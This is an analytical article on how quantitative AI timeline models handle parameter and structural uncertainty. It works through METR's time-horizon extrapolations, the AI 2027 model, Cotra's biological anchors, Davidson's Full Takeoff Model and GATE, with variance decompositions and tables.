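# Structural and parameter uncertainty in quantitative models of AI timelines

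## How a timeline model produces a distribution of dates, and what the distribution leaves out

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as writing software as well as the best human engineers or doing AI research without human help. Some forecasters survey experts, some rely on their own judgement, and others build quantitative models. A timeline model is a set of equations and input estimates that yields a date, or a distribution of dates, for an AI milestone. The equations might link spending on chips to the computation used to train an AI system, and that computation to what the system can do. The inputs are numbers such as the yearly growth in spending.

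Nobody knows the inputs to a timeline model exactly, so most modellers give each one a range and report a median date with an interval around it. Critics object to treating the width of that interval as a full measure of the forecaster's uncertainty, because the modeller varies the inputs but assumes the equations are correct.

### From input ranges to dates

One small example is the model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The model has two equations and eight inputs. One equation sets how quickly research makes AI software more efficient. The other converts effective compute, meaning training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, into the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The equations form a feedback loop. As AI takes over more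 tasks, human researchers concentrate on the rest, research goes faster, and efficiency rises further.

METR gave most inputs a range. It put the share of tasks that AI could already do in January 2026 between 25% and 50%, and an exponent for how much harder each further improvement in software gets between 0.3 and 1. METR used a triangular distribution for each range, in which the probability rises in a straight line to a peak and then falls in a straight line to zero.

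The dates come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times, each time drawing a random value for every input from its range. Each run steps the equations forward from 2026 and records when the share of automated tasks passes 99%. The middle date across all the runs is the median, which for METR fell in 2032. Cutting off the earliest and latest tenths of the dates leaves an 80% credible interval, a range that holds the true date with 80% probability, *given the model and the data*.

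More runs do not remove the qualification at the end of that definition. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents the model behind AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. When Lifland revised the model in May 2025, he used 5,000 runs to measure the effect of each change, and warned that this left the medians uncertain by a month or two. Five million runs would shrink that sampling noise to almost nothing, but they would use the same equations, and if those equations are wrong, the result would be a precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

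### Parameter uncertainty and structural uncertainty

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, wrote a model as a pair, M = (S, θ), where S is the structural assumptions, such as the form of an equation, and θ is the parameters, whose meaning depends on the structure chosen. In a timeline model, parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the right input values, assuming the equations are right. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model has the right equations, variables and milestone definition.

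Draper criticized analysts for routinely allowing for uncertainty in a model's parameters but not in its structure. They search the data for a single best structure and then proceed as if they knew it to be correct. The search itself is evidence that they did not know, but the final interval does not account for that uncertainty. Draper wrote that analysts often find out afterwards that the interval was too narrow.

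The most visible structural choice in a timeline model is the shape of the growth curve. Much recent work forecasts an AI's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers measure it by estimating how long each task takes a human expert, fitting a curve for the AI's chance of success against task length, and finding the length at which the curve crosses the stated rate. The horizon has doubled repeatedly, but the current doubling time doesn't determine whether each future doubling will take as long as the last, so the modeler has to choose an equation that specifies this.

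Lifland assigned a 45% probability to constant doubling times, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and 10% to slowing growth. Jurkovic assigned 50%, 40% and 10%. They argued that growth might accelerate because, at least for people, the step from one-month to two-month projects seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day projects. They doubted whether this applies to AI, because it had so far solved tasks more through knowledge than through general reasoning. They thought growth could slow if each longer horizon requires a great deal of training on tasks of that length.

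A modeller also decides which quantities to include, and uncertainty about an omitted quantity adds nothing to the spread of dates. METR did not model research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, as a separate ability, or track how AI's effects on the wider economy might feed back into AI progress. Lifland and Jurkovic let AI speed up the research that improves AI, and Lifland's median estimate was that AI able to do all coding work would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5. A model that omits this feedback loop in effect fixes the multiplier at 1, with no uncertainty.

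The last kind of choice is the threshold that represents the milestone. In *Timelines Forecast*, the milestone is the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. No benchmark measures this directly, so the two forecasters each estimated the time horizon that would correspond to it. Lifland's median was 10 years of human work, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Although they worked on the same model, their medians differed by a factor of 80, or more than six doublings.

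The disagreement is partly about the length of the time horizon and partly about whether that length means anything. In a note on the limits of its own measure, METR (2026) asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or could do the whole job alone. METR says the question has no right answer, because its tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human.

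### One input range, two intervals

An example shows how much a single structural choice can matter. Suppose the time horizon is 5 hours and must reach 250,000 hours, or 125 working years of 2,000 hours each. The starting value is close to the 4 hours 49 minutes that METR reported for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, in January 2026. That figure is nearly a year old and serves only as a starting point. The target is well inside Lifland's range. The increase is 50,000-fold, or about 15.6 doublings.

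We can assume the first doubling takes between 4 and 7 months, with every value in between equally likely. This range reasonably reflects the evidence. METR's long-run trend is one doubling every 6 to 7 months, and Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months after giving weight to faster recent data.

If every doubling takes the same time T₀, the total is

T = n × T₀

where n is the number of doublings. That gives 62 to 109 months. If instead each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which is the figure Lifland and Jurkovic used for superexponential growth, the doublings take T₀, 0.9T₀, 0.81T₀ and so on. They add up to

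T = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

or 32 to 56 months. Counted from January 2026, constant doublings reach the target between early 2031 and early 2035, and shrinking doublings between late 2028 and late 2030.

The two intervals do not overlap, although they come from the same starting point, target and input range. A forecaster who picked one curve and simulated it without error would have reported an interval that excludes every date possible under the other. Weighting the curves equally puts half the probability below 56 months and half above 62, so the median falls in a gap that has zero probability under both curves.

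An identity called the law of total variance separates the two sources of spread. Variance measures how widely a quantity scatters around its average. With T for the time to the milestone and M for the choice of structure,

Var(T) = E[Var(T|M)] + Var(E[T|M])

The term E[Var(T|M)] is the within-structure variance, the spread of dates within each curve, averaged over the curves. The term Var(E[T|M]) is the between-structure variance, the spread of the curves' average dates around the overall average.

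In the example, the constant curve has a mean of 85.9 months and a variance of 183, and the shrinking curve has a mean of 44.4 months and a variance of 49. With equal weights, the within-structure variance is 116, the average of 183 and 49. The means are 41.5 months apart, so each is 20.7 months from the overall average, and the between-structure variance is 20.7 squared, about 430. The total variance is 546, and close to four fifths of it comes from the choice of curve. Draper proposed using this sum to audit any forecast, and observed that an analyst who commits to a single structure sets the between-structure term to zero, "often inappropriately".

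Equal weights favor the faster curve, but the result does not depend on them. With 90% on constant doublings and 10% on shrinking ones, the choice of curve still accounts for nearly half the variance. Lifland and Jurkovic also allowed for a slowdown in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. Adding that curve, which needs 137 to 240 months, increases the share. With Lifland's odds of 45, 45 and 10, the choice of curve accounts for about nine tenths of the variance.

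Measurement error shifts the forecast date less than the choice of curve does. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The two ends are 3.5 doublings apart, which at 5.5 months per doubling shifts the date by 19 months. Changing the curve shifts the average date by more than twice as much.

However, the curves give nearly the same date for a closer target, such as one month of work. METR counts a month as 167 hours, which is just over five doublings from the start. The table compares this target with a nearer one and two more distant ones.

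| Target horizon | Doublings from 5 hours | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | Share of variance due to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1.7 | 7 to 12 months | 6 to 11 months | 1% |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 5.1 | 20 to 35 months | 17 to 29 months | 29% |
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 8.6 | 35 to 61 months | 24 to 42 months | 57% |
| 250,000 hours (125 working years) | 15.6 | 62 to 109 months | 32 to 56 months | 79% |

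The model's structure matters more the further one extrapolates. Under constant doublings, the total time grows without limit as the target rises, but under shrinking doublings it can never exceed ten times the first doubling, or 40 to 70 months, because the later doublings take almost no time. The shrinking curve would therefore reach an infinite time horizon within six years. METR sees a good argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, and that growth must therefore become superexponential at some point.

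Better measurement has not settled which curve is right because the two hardly differ in the range that researchers can measure reliably. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. With a first doubling of 5.5 months, the curves reach 16 hours about ten days apart, as the 16-hour row shows, but they reach 125 working years three and a half years apart. Older measurements help to tell the curves apart, but only if we assume that progress has followed one curve throughout the record.

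### Turning a structural choice into a parameter

The line between structure and parameter can be moved. In the example, replace the fixed 0.9 with an input r, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before:

T = T₀ × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Setting r to 0.9 gives the shrinking curve. As r approaches 1, the formula turns into the constant curve, and values above 1 describe a slowdown. The choice between equations becomes a choice of r, which a Monte Carlo simulation can draw from a range like any other parameter. Values between 0.9 and 1 fill the gap between the two intervals. For example, with r at 0.95 and a first doubling time of 5.5 months, the target arrives after about 61 months.

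Draper called this continuous model expansion. His early example was from 1962, when the statisticians George Box and George Tiao reanalyzed Charles Darwin's measurements of plant heights. An earlier analysis had assumed the errors followed the bell curve. Box and Tiao added a parameter that varies the shape of the error distribution from flat, through the bell curve, to sharply peaked, and averaged over its possible values.

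Timeline modellers have done the same thing. In the May 2025 revision, Lifland made the rate at which doubling times shrink an uncertain input, and his median moved by one month. The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 model at the end of 2025, has an input called the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the time horizon gets. A value below 1 means superexponential growth. According to METR, changing this input alone can move the arrival of an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that an AI company would rather keep than all its human coders, between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to estimate it.

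Relabelling a structural assumption as a parameter brings the doubt about it into the simulation, where it widens the interval and readers can see which input is responsible. The range for r must still be chosen, usually by judgement, and other structural assumptions remain. In the formula with r, doubling times still change by the same ratio at every step, which rules out a trend that holds steady for years and then bends. The formula also still depends on the time horizon being the right thing to extrapolate. Similarly, Lifland's range for the threshold, from one month to 1,200 years, is an ordinary input, but the premise that some horizon on METR's kind of task corresponds to a superhuman coder remains a structural assumption.

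Whether an uncertainty counts as parameter or structural therefore depends on the stated set of equations, and Draper noted that one can often divide the same model into structure and parameters in more than one way. Anyone who claims that some share of a forecast's variance is structural needs to state which division they used.

### What widening the inputs cannot repair

Defenders of timeline models usually say that the models' intervals are already very wide. Lifland's first time-horizon model, for example, gave an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039, so it seems odd to call it overconfident.

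But widening the range of a model's inputs does not account for doubt about its equations. In the worked example, a forecaster who considers only constant doubling times could stretch the interval down to 32 months by letting the first doubling take as little as 2.1 months. The interval would then cover the early dates that the shrinking curve produces, but it would also imply that the next doubling, which researchers will soon be able to observe, might take only nine weeks. The shrinking curve does not imply this. If the next doubling then took five months, the forecaster would rule out the early dates, even though the case for them rests on later doublings getting shorter and the observation would not weaken it.

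Leaving a possibility out of a model also distorts how the model updates on new data. Draper cites Cromwell's rule, which says that a possibility that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability whatever the evidence. If growth is accelerating but the model allows only a constant doubling time, each fast new data point slightly shortens the estimated doubling time. The forecast date moves earlier with every update and the interval around it may even narrow, but nothing in the output shows that the curve is wrong.

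The strongest form of the criticism is that a distribution from one set of equations leaves out uncertainty about the equations themselves, which no one has shown to be small. In timeline forecasting there is reason to expect it to be large, because rival equations agree over the range that has been measured but diverge at the milestones being forecast. Collecting more data will not be enough to identify the right equations. Draper showed that with only ten yes-or-no observations, the set of all possible models already has more than a thousand dimensions, and that it grows far faster than the evidence for choosing among them. Formal remedies such as averaging over several structures can therefore cover only the structures that someone thought to include.

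Accounting for structural uncertainty does not always widen a forecast, though. In the 16-hour row of the table, the even mixture of both curves has a slightly smaller variance than the constant curve alone, because the two means are almost equal and the shrinking curve has the smaller variance. Draper reports that Box and Tiao's expanded model could also leave less uncertainty than the one it replaced. The criticism also leaves open whether a forecast is too early or too late, since shrinking doubling times make the date earlier and lengthening ones make it later.

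Modellers know that their distributions leave things out. Lifland and Jurkovic, whose model titotal criticised in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published a separate "all-things-considered" forecast alongside the simulated one. Lifland's time-horizon simulation gave a median of 2027 for the superhuman coder, while his all-things-considered median was 2030, with an interval that ran past 2050. He made this adjustment by judgement, outside the equations, so no simulation could check its size.

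## Biological anchors and the compute-based models that followed it

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, was one of the first detailed timeline models of the 2020s, and it already included a good deal of structural uncertainty. It estimated the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra did not know which theory of AI's requirements was right, so she combined six in one forecast and gave each a weight. Her median was near 2050. Later analysts put newer figures into a related model and got dates around 2030, a shift that Cotra's mixture had only partly allowed for.

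The model compares the computation needed to train a transformative system using 2020 algorithms with the computation someone could afford to buy in a given year. Computation is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). The forecast date is the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

### Six hypotheses about the requirement

Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra looked to biology for quantities to anchor the estimate. Three of her hypotheses start from the speed of the brain. They assume a neural network that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", a second's worth of experience at human pace. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain itself. The training cost is then

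training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

where F is the computation per subjective second and P is the number of adjustable connections in the network, about 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α describe how the need for training data grows with the size of the network, and α is around 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience the system must go through before its training can tell whether it did well. (It is not the same thing as METR's time horizon.)

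Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Because H multiplies everything else, and a year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, this input alone can move the median compute requirement from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP. She split the range into short, medium and long horizons and treated them as separate hypotheses.

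The lifetime hypothesis instead counts the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because existing AI systems need far more data than a child does. The evolution hypothesis counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. She assumed the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and arrived at 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ FLOP. The genome hypothesis keeps the brain-sized network but assumes the number of parameters to learn is closer to the number of bytes in human DNA.

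| Hypothesis | What determines the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human upbringing, times about 1,000 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale network, as many learned values as bytes in the genome | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after months or years | 15% |
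| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of the six | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | 10% |

Training AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around a million dollars. Cotra reasoned that if that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to about zero and discounted requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with the discount shrinking as the requirement rose. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime distribution and 10% in the short-horizon one, and she allowed for the loss when she weighted the distributions.

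Unusually for a timeline model, the last row of the table assigns an explicit probability to the framework being wrong. Cotra thought a figure nearer 25% was defensible, but not 50% or more. She had no way to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need if the framework were wrong, so she assumed that in that case it would not arrive this century.

### From the requirement to a date

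The supply side of the model is much simpler. It has three trends: cheaper hardware, growing budgets, and better algorithms, which reduce the compute required. Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithms.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. An older survey of six other fields suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months. Cotra lengthened these halving times because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the resulting rate of progress at about 30% a year.

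Cotra projected that computation per dollar would double every two and a half years. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow quickly to about $200 billion and then by only 3% a year.

Together these gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's earlier essay on the draft, *Biological Anchors*. Cotra also published a conservative forecast with a median of 2090 and an aggressive one with a median of 2040. When she announced the draft, she warned that she had concentrated on the structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux".

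### What the mixture varies and what it holds fixed

The six hypotheses differ in which natural process they treat as informative, and their central values range from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Alexander says that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would take 25 years to grow by the fourteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between the lowest and highest values. The mixture therefore has a large between-structure variance.

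But the six structures differ only in how they estimate the computation required. In all of them, a fixed amount of computation would suffice, and the supply grows towards it along the same path. Better algorithms only reduce the amount required. AI systems that fall short of the target do not speed up research or raise budgets, and a shortage of data never causes delays. Since every hypothesis shares these assumptions, reweighting the hypotheses cannot show what would happen if one of the assumptions failed.

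The supply path also has no probability distribution of its own. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the forecast was overconfident because it treats the price trend and algorithmic progress as single values, which is a complaint about parameter uncertainty. Cotra spread her probability over fourteen orders of magnitude of required compute, but then applied fixed growth rates to the result.

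The probability reserved for "none of the six" can only make the forecast later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, describes it in a guide to the report as an allowance for every anchor being too low. The report reserves no matching probability for transformative AI needing less compute than the anchors imply, and the AlphaStar adjustment removed some of the probability previously assigned to that case.

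### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the method altogether in a 2021 essay. He saw no reason why the amount of computation inside animals should indicate how much an engineered system will need. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that no one could describe as faster algorithmic progress. Alexander's example is the airplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but engineers could build by 1920. That change can't be described well as a rate of improvement in the methods of 1900.

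The objection is that the model has the wrong variables. That flaw could make the 2050 estimate either too early or too late, but Yudkowsky argued separately that it was too late. He reasoned that if existing methods would need until the 2050s, many people would spend the intervening decades looking for better ones, and some would probably succeed. Either deep learning or another method would therefore produce transformative AI sooner than Cotra thought.

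Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. He said that Cotra had not claimed to know how people would build transformative AI, and that her compute estimates were not an overall view of timelines. He gave his preferred reading of the report in the title of another essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

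If we read the model as an upper bound, Yudkowsky's new approach is no longer a problem for it. The model then describes an expensive route that would probably work, and any cleverer route would only bring the date forward. However, Cotra published a median, which a bound does not have. Karnofsky called the method the biggest input to his thinking about timelines, apart from his trust in other people's judgement. The draft asked readers not to share its key graphs in isolation, but people can repeat a date of 2050 more easily than the argument for treating it as an upper limit.

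The dispute resumed around the turn of 2026, after most forecasts had shifted to much earlier dates. Yudkowsky wrote that "I don't know" would have been a better answer than the report's numbers, and that he had called its timelines too long only because people pressed him to say which way they were wrong. A critic replied that Yudkowsky's public remarks had implied a forecast of around 2028 to 2030. If AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after 2037, which the critic thought about as likely as not, that implied forecast will have been less accurate than Cotra's explicit one.

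Another participant asked why Yudkowsky had said which way the estimate erred, since someone who thinks an estimator is invalid could just say that if AI comes late, it won't be for the reasons in the model. Yudkowsky answered that people who offer an estimator as the best available anchor for a median may fairly ask a critic which way it errs. Both have a point, but Yudkowsky's argument for an earlier date did not depend on the anchors being invalid, and so far it has held up better than his expectation of a new approach. As of February 2026, Alexander saw no shift of the kind Yudkowsky had described, and attributed most of the progress since 2020 to more computation and better algorithms.

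### Adding automation: the Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written at Open Philanthropy, made the first large change to the models' shared structure. It kept Cotra's distribution for the training requirement but let AI help produce more AI. Its Full Takeoff Model estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

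Davidson's model depends first on the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute AI needs to do all tasks than to do 20% of them. He had only weak evidence for its size. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans suggested about two. He settled on four and thought anything from one to eight plausible. In his best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶.

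The time to cross the gap depends on research and spending. In Davidson's model, researchers and AI systems supply labour, and computing power runs the experiments that software research needs. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In a CES function, more of one input can partly make up for a lack of another, and a single parameter sets how much.

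When AI takes over a share x of the tasks, output rises for two reasons. People concentrate on the tasks that remain, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). AI systems can also do their own share in far greater volume than people did, although the remaining human tasks limit how much this helps. With Davidson's best guess for that limit, the total gain lies between

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. Automation multiplies a year's research in the same way. In the model, each doubling of cumulative software research gives about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, and each doubling of cumulative hardware research gives about five doublings of computation per dollar. Better software and hardware increase the effective compute of the next training run, so AI can do more tasks, and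 the loop repeats. Investment speeds up when AI can automate about 6% of tasks and investors notice its value, a point Davidson called "wake up".

Davidson published results with and without the loop. His best-guess scenario takes about 12 years to go from 20% to 100% with human investment alone, and about 5 years with automation. This one structural choice changes the result by more than a factor of two. Few modellers have isolated the effect of a single structural choice so cleanly.

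The Monte Carlo simulation gave a median of 2.9 years and an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5. Davidson then widened the interval by eye, to between 0.3 and 20 years, because the model left out sudden jumps in ability and delays in training and deploying AI.

The loop also brought the arrival date forward. The median year for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model with the same distribution of training requirements. Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to the work of earlier AI systems and about two to faster growth in spending. For the same model, the technical description gives a median of 2045, and a single run with Davidson's preferred inputs gives 2040.

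### GATE: making investment part of the model

Cotra and Davidson both set the growth of spending by hand. *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates it instead. Epoch AI, which had programmed the Full Takeoff Model for Davidson, built GATE from three linked modules. The first turns investment in chips and research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into automation by widening the range of tasks AI can do and increasing the number of "digital workers" available for each. The third calculates economic output and how much of it is reinvested in AI.

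An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest over time to give a typical household the most consumption, with future consumption discounted. In the basic version, the planner foresees everything. Spending on AI therefore rises when the returns justify it, subject to costs for expanding too quickly, and the modeller no longer has to specify when investors will recognise AI's potential. The modeller instead has to make another structural assumption, that investors behave roughly like an ideal planner.

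GATE has an optional "uncertainty add-on" that makes the simulated planner uncertain about how much compute automation will require and lets it learn over time. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. The add-on changes the simulated economy, but it does not represent uncertainty about GATE itself, and the risk that the model's equations are wrong stays the same.

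Epoch AI listed several ways the equations might be wrong. The model leaves out the supply and quality of data. It represents all algorithmic progress with a single number and assumes a fixed list of tasks, although new kinds of work may appear as old ones disappear. It also ignores productivity growth from research unrelated to AI.

GATE takes its compute requirement from Cotra by way of Davidson. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), GATE predicts AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that can do essentially all cognitive work) in 2034 with its median inputs. The AI Futures Model comes from the same line of models, but it estimates the requirement from METR's time horizons rather than the brain.

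### How new inputs moved the date from 2040 to 2030

By 2025, five years of data were available on the quantities Cotra had extrapolated. John Crox compared her assumptions and Davidson's with Epoch AI's measurements. According to Alexander's summary, both forecasters were close on spending and hardware prices but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year rather than the assumed 30%. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

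Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but the faster growth accounts for only about half of the shift, because Crox also lowered the training requirement. He judged that the best systems of 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's curve put full automation a little over five orders of magnitude above that point, at 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with the 10³⁶ that Davidson had used.

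| Inputs to the Full Takeoff Model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's best guesses | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox's headline figure of "around 2030" is an average over central, aggressive and conservative scenarios, which range from 2026 to 2035. The AI Futures Project reports medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s from the updated model.

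The two changes rest on evidence of very different quality. Epoch AI measured the growth rates, but the 2.5% is a judgement that Crox admitted was hard to ground in data, and he thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible. The 2.5% also replaces the biological anchor. The model still includes a training requirement, but its value now comes from an impression of what current AI can do instead of from brains, genomes or worms.

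### What the old distribution had allowed for

Under Cotra's mixture, the lower requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP would have been on the low side but not very surprising. The mixture put a quarter of its weight on the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, whose central values are at or below 10³¹ FLOP, and its other distributions also gave some probability to values that low.

It had no room for the faster growth, since the growth rates had no distribution. A rough calculation shows how much that mattered. Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold a year, crossing it takes just under 22 years. At 10.7-fold it takes less than 12. Correcting only the algorithms, and leaving Cotra's compute trend alone, brings it down to 13. (Her actual median was later than this arithmetic implies because spending slows after $200 billion.)

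The resulting forecast had a very wide range and put little probability on what now look like the right dates. Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. He also thinks the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because removing every hypothesis except the medium-horizon one barely changes the estimate. That is true of the median, but it cannot be true of the width of the range, since nearly all of that width came from the anchors.

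Davidson's simulation varied more inputs, including the returns to research, but its results still depended on the growth assumptions. An aggressive version with a median compute requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, lower than Cotra's, gave a median date of late 2033 and only about a 28% chance of a date before 2030.

None of this shows that 2030 is correct. The milestone has not resolved, and what we can score so far is the inputs.

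### An error of parameters that began as one of structure

By the definitions used here, most of the correction was to parameters. Crox kept Davidson's equations but changed their input values, which moved the date by about eleven years. Davidson's new feedback loop, a structural change, had moved Cotra's date by about six years. In this family of models, correcting wrong inputs has changed the forecast date more than adding the one missing mechanism whose effect anyone has measured.

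Alexander suggests that using distributions instead of fixed values might have exposed algorithmic progress as a crucial term. An ordinary Monte Carlo simulation probably would have done so, which would have been useful, but it might not have prevented the problem. The blogger nostalgebraist had already complained that the seemingly complicated model depended on one or two numbers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the others.

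But the distribution would have needed to include faster progress than Cotra's sources supported. They gave halving times of 13 to 36 months, while progress of 200% a year corresponds to a halving time of about seven and a half months. Even with a halving time of 13 months, crossing the twelve orders of magnitude takes about 17 years.

Cotra went wrong in relying on these sources because of a structural assumption. Her model assumes that algorithmic progress happens at the same rate everywhere, so it uses a measurement on image classifiers to estimate progress towards transformative AI. Alexander reports that later research found the rate varies by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and tasks at the frontier. AlexNet's task was an easy one. Cotra worried that a narrow benchmark might be unrepresentative, but she expected it to make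 progress look too fast, so she adjusted her estimate in the wrong direction.

The error appears in the model as a bad parameter value, and replacing the value repairs the output, but the error came from assuming that there was a single value to measure. GATE still makes that simplification, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and so does the updated Full Takeoff Model. Both now use a rate measured closer to the frontier. Modelers still have to judge whether that rate will hold for the next five orders of magnitude, which is the same kind of question Cotra faced in 2020.

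### How many independent models there are

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss the reliability of surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models in a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They cite the move from 2040 to 2030 as a case of newer trend data changing a model's central estimate. They credit Davidson mainly with making his assumptions explicit, which they say showed that disagreements about the speed of automation largely determine whether a person expects a gradual or a sudden transition.

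The choice of milestone matters at least as much. In a 2023 survey cited in the review, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The compute-based models also use different milestones. Cotra forecast transformative AI, while Davidson's final milestone is the automation of all cognitive tasks, which is more demanding. The ten years between their medians therefore slightly understate the effect of Davidson's changes.

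Sarma and colleagues also find that the field draws on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, has no resolved forecasts to check calibration against, and has no independent validation of its influential models. They want outsiders to challenge the core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes, as climate modellers and macroeconomic forecasters do.

Overlapping groups of people developed the three models. Open Philanthropy published Cotra's biological anchors report and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI programmed the Full Takeoff Model, supplied the measurements that Crox used to correct it, and built GATE. Cotra gave Davidson feedback on his report, as did Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on AI 2027. This overlap isn't improper, and a small field could hardly avoid it. But GATE gives 2034 and the updated Full Takeoff Model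 gives about 2030, and the closeness of these dates is weak evidence that either is right, because the two models share a compute requirement, a theory of automation and some programmers.

Sarma and colleagues are more encouraged by agreement between different methods. Surveys, markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, which they think strengthens the signal, though they add that every method has serious limits. There is a reason to discount this agreement somewhat further, because they also describe Cotra's and Davidson's models as shaping expectations across research, industry and government, and the people who answer surveys and trade in prediction markets come from that same audience.

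## METR's time-horizon trend: several curves fit the data and give different dates

The compute-based models lacked a direct measurement of how far AI was from their milestones. In March 2025, METR published the time horizon, a measurement that forecasters could extrapolate. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Researchers who fitted different curves to METR's data in 2025 and 2026 got dates that were years apart, and the data gave little reason to prefer one curve over another.

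### From test results to a one-month forecast

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested AIs on 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The tasks range from ones that take a person a few seconds, such as picking the script out of four file names, to ones that take around 30 hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It estimated the lengths of the other tasks. Each AI attempted each task about eight times.

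The first step fits a curve to each AI's results separately:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the AI's time horizon, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

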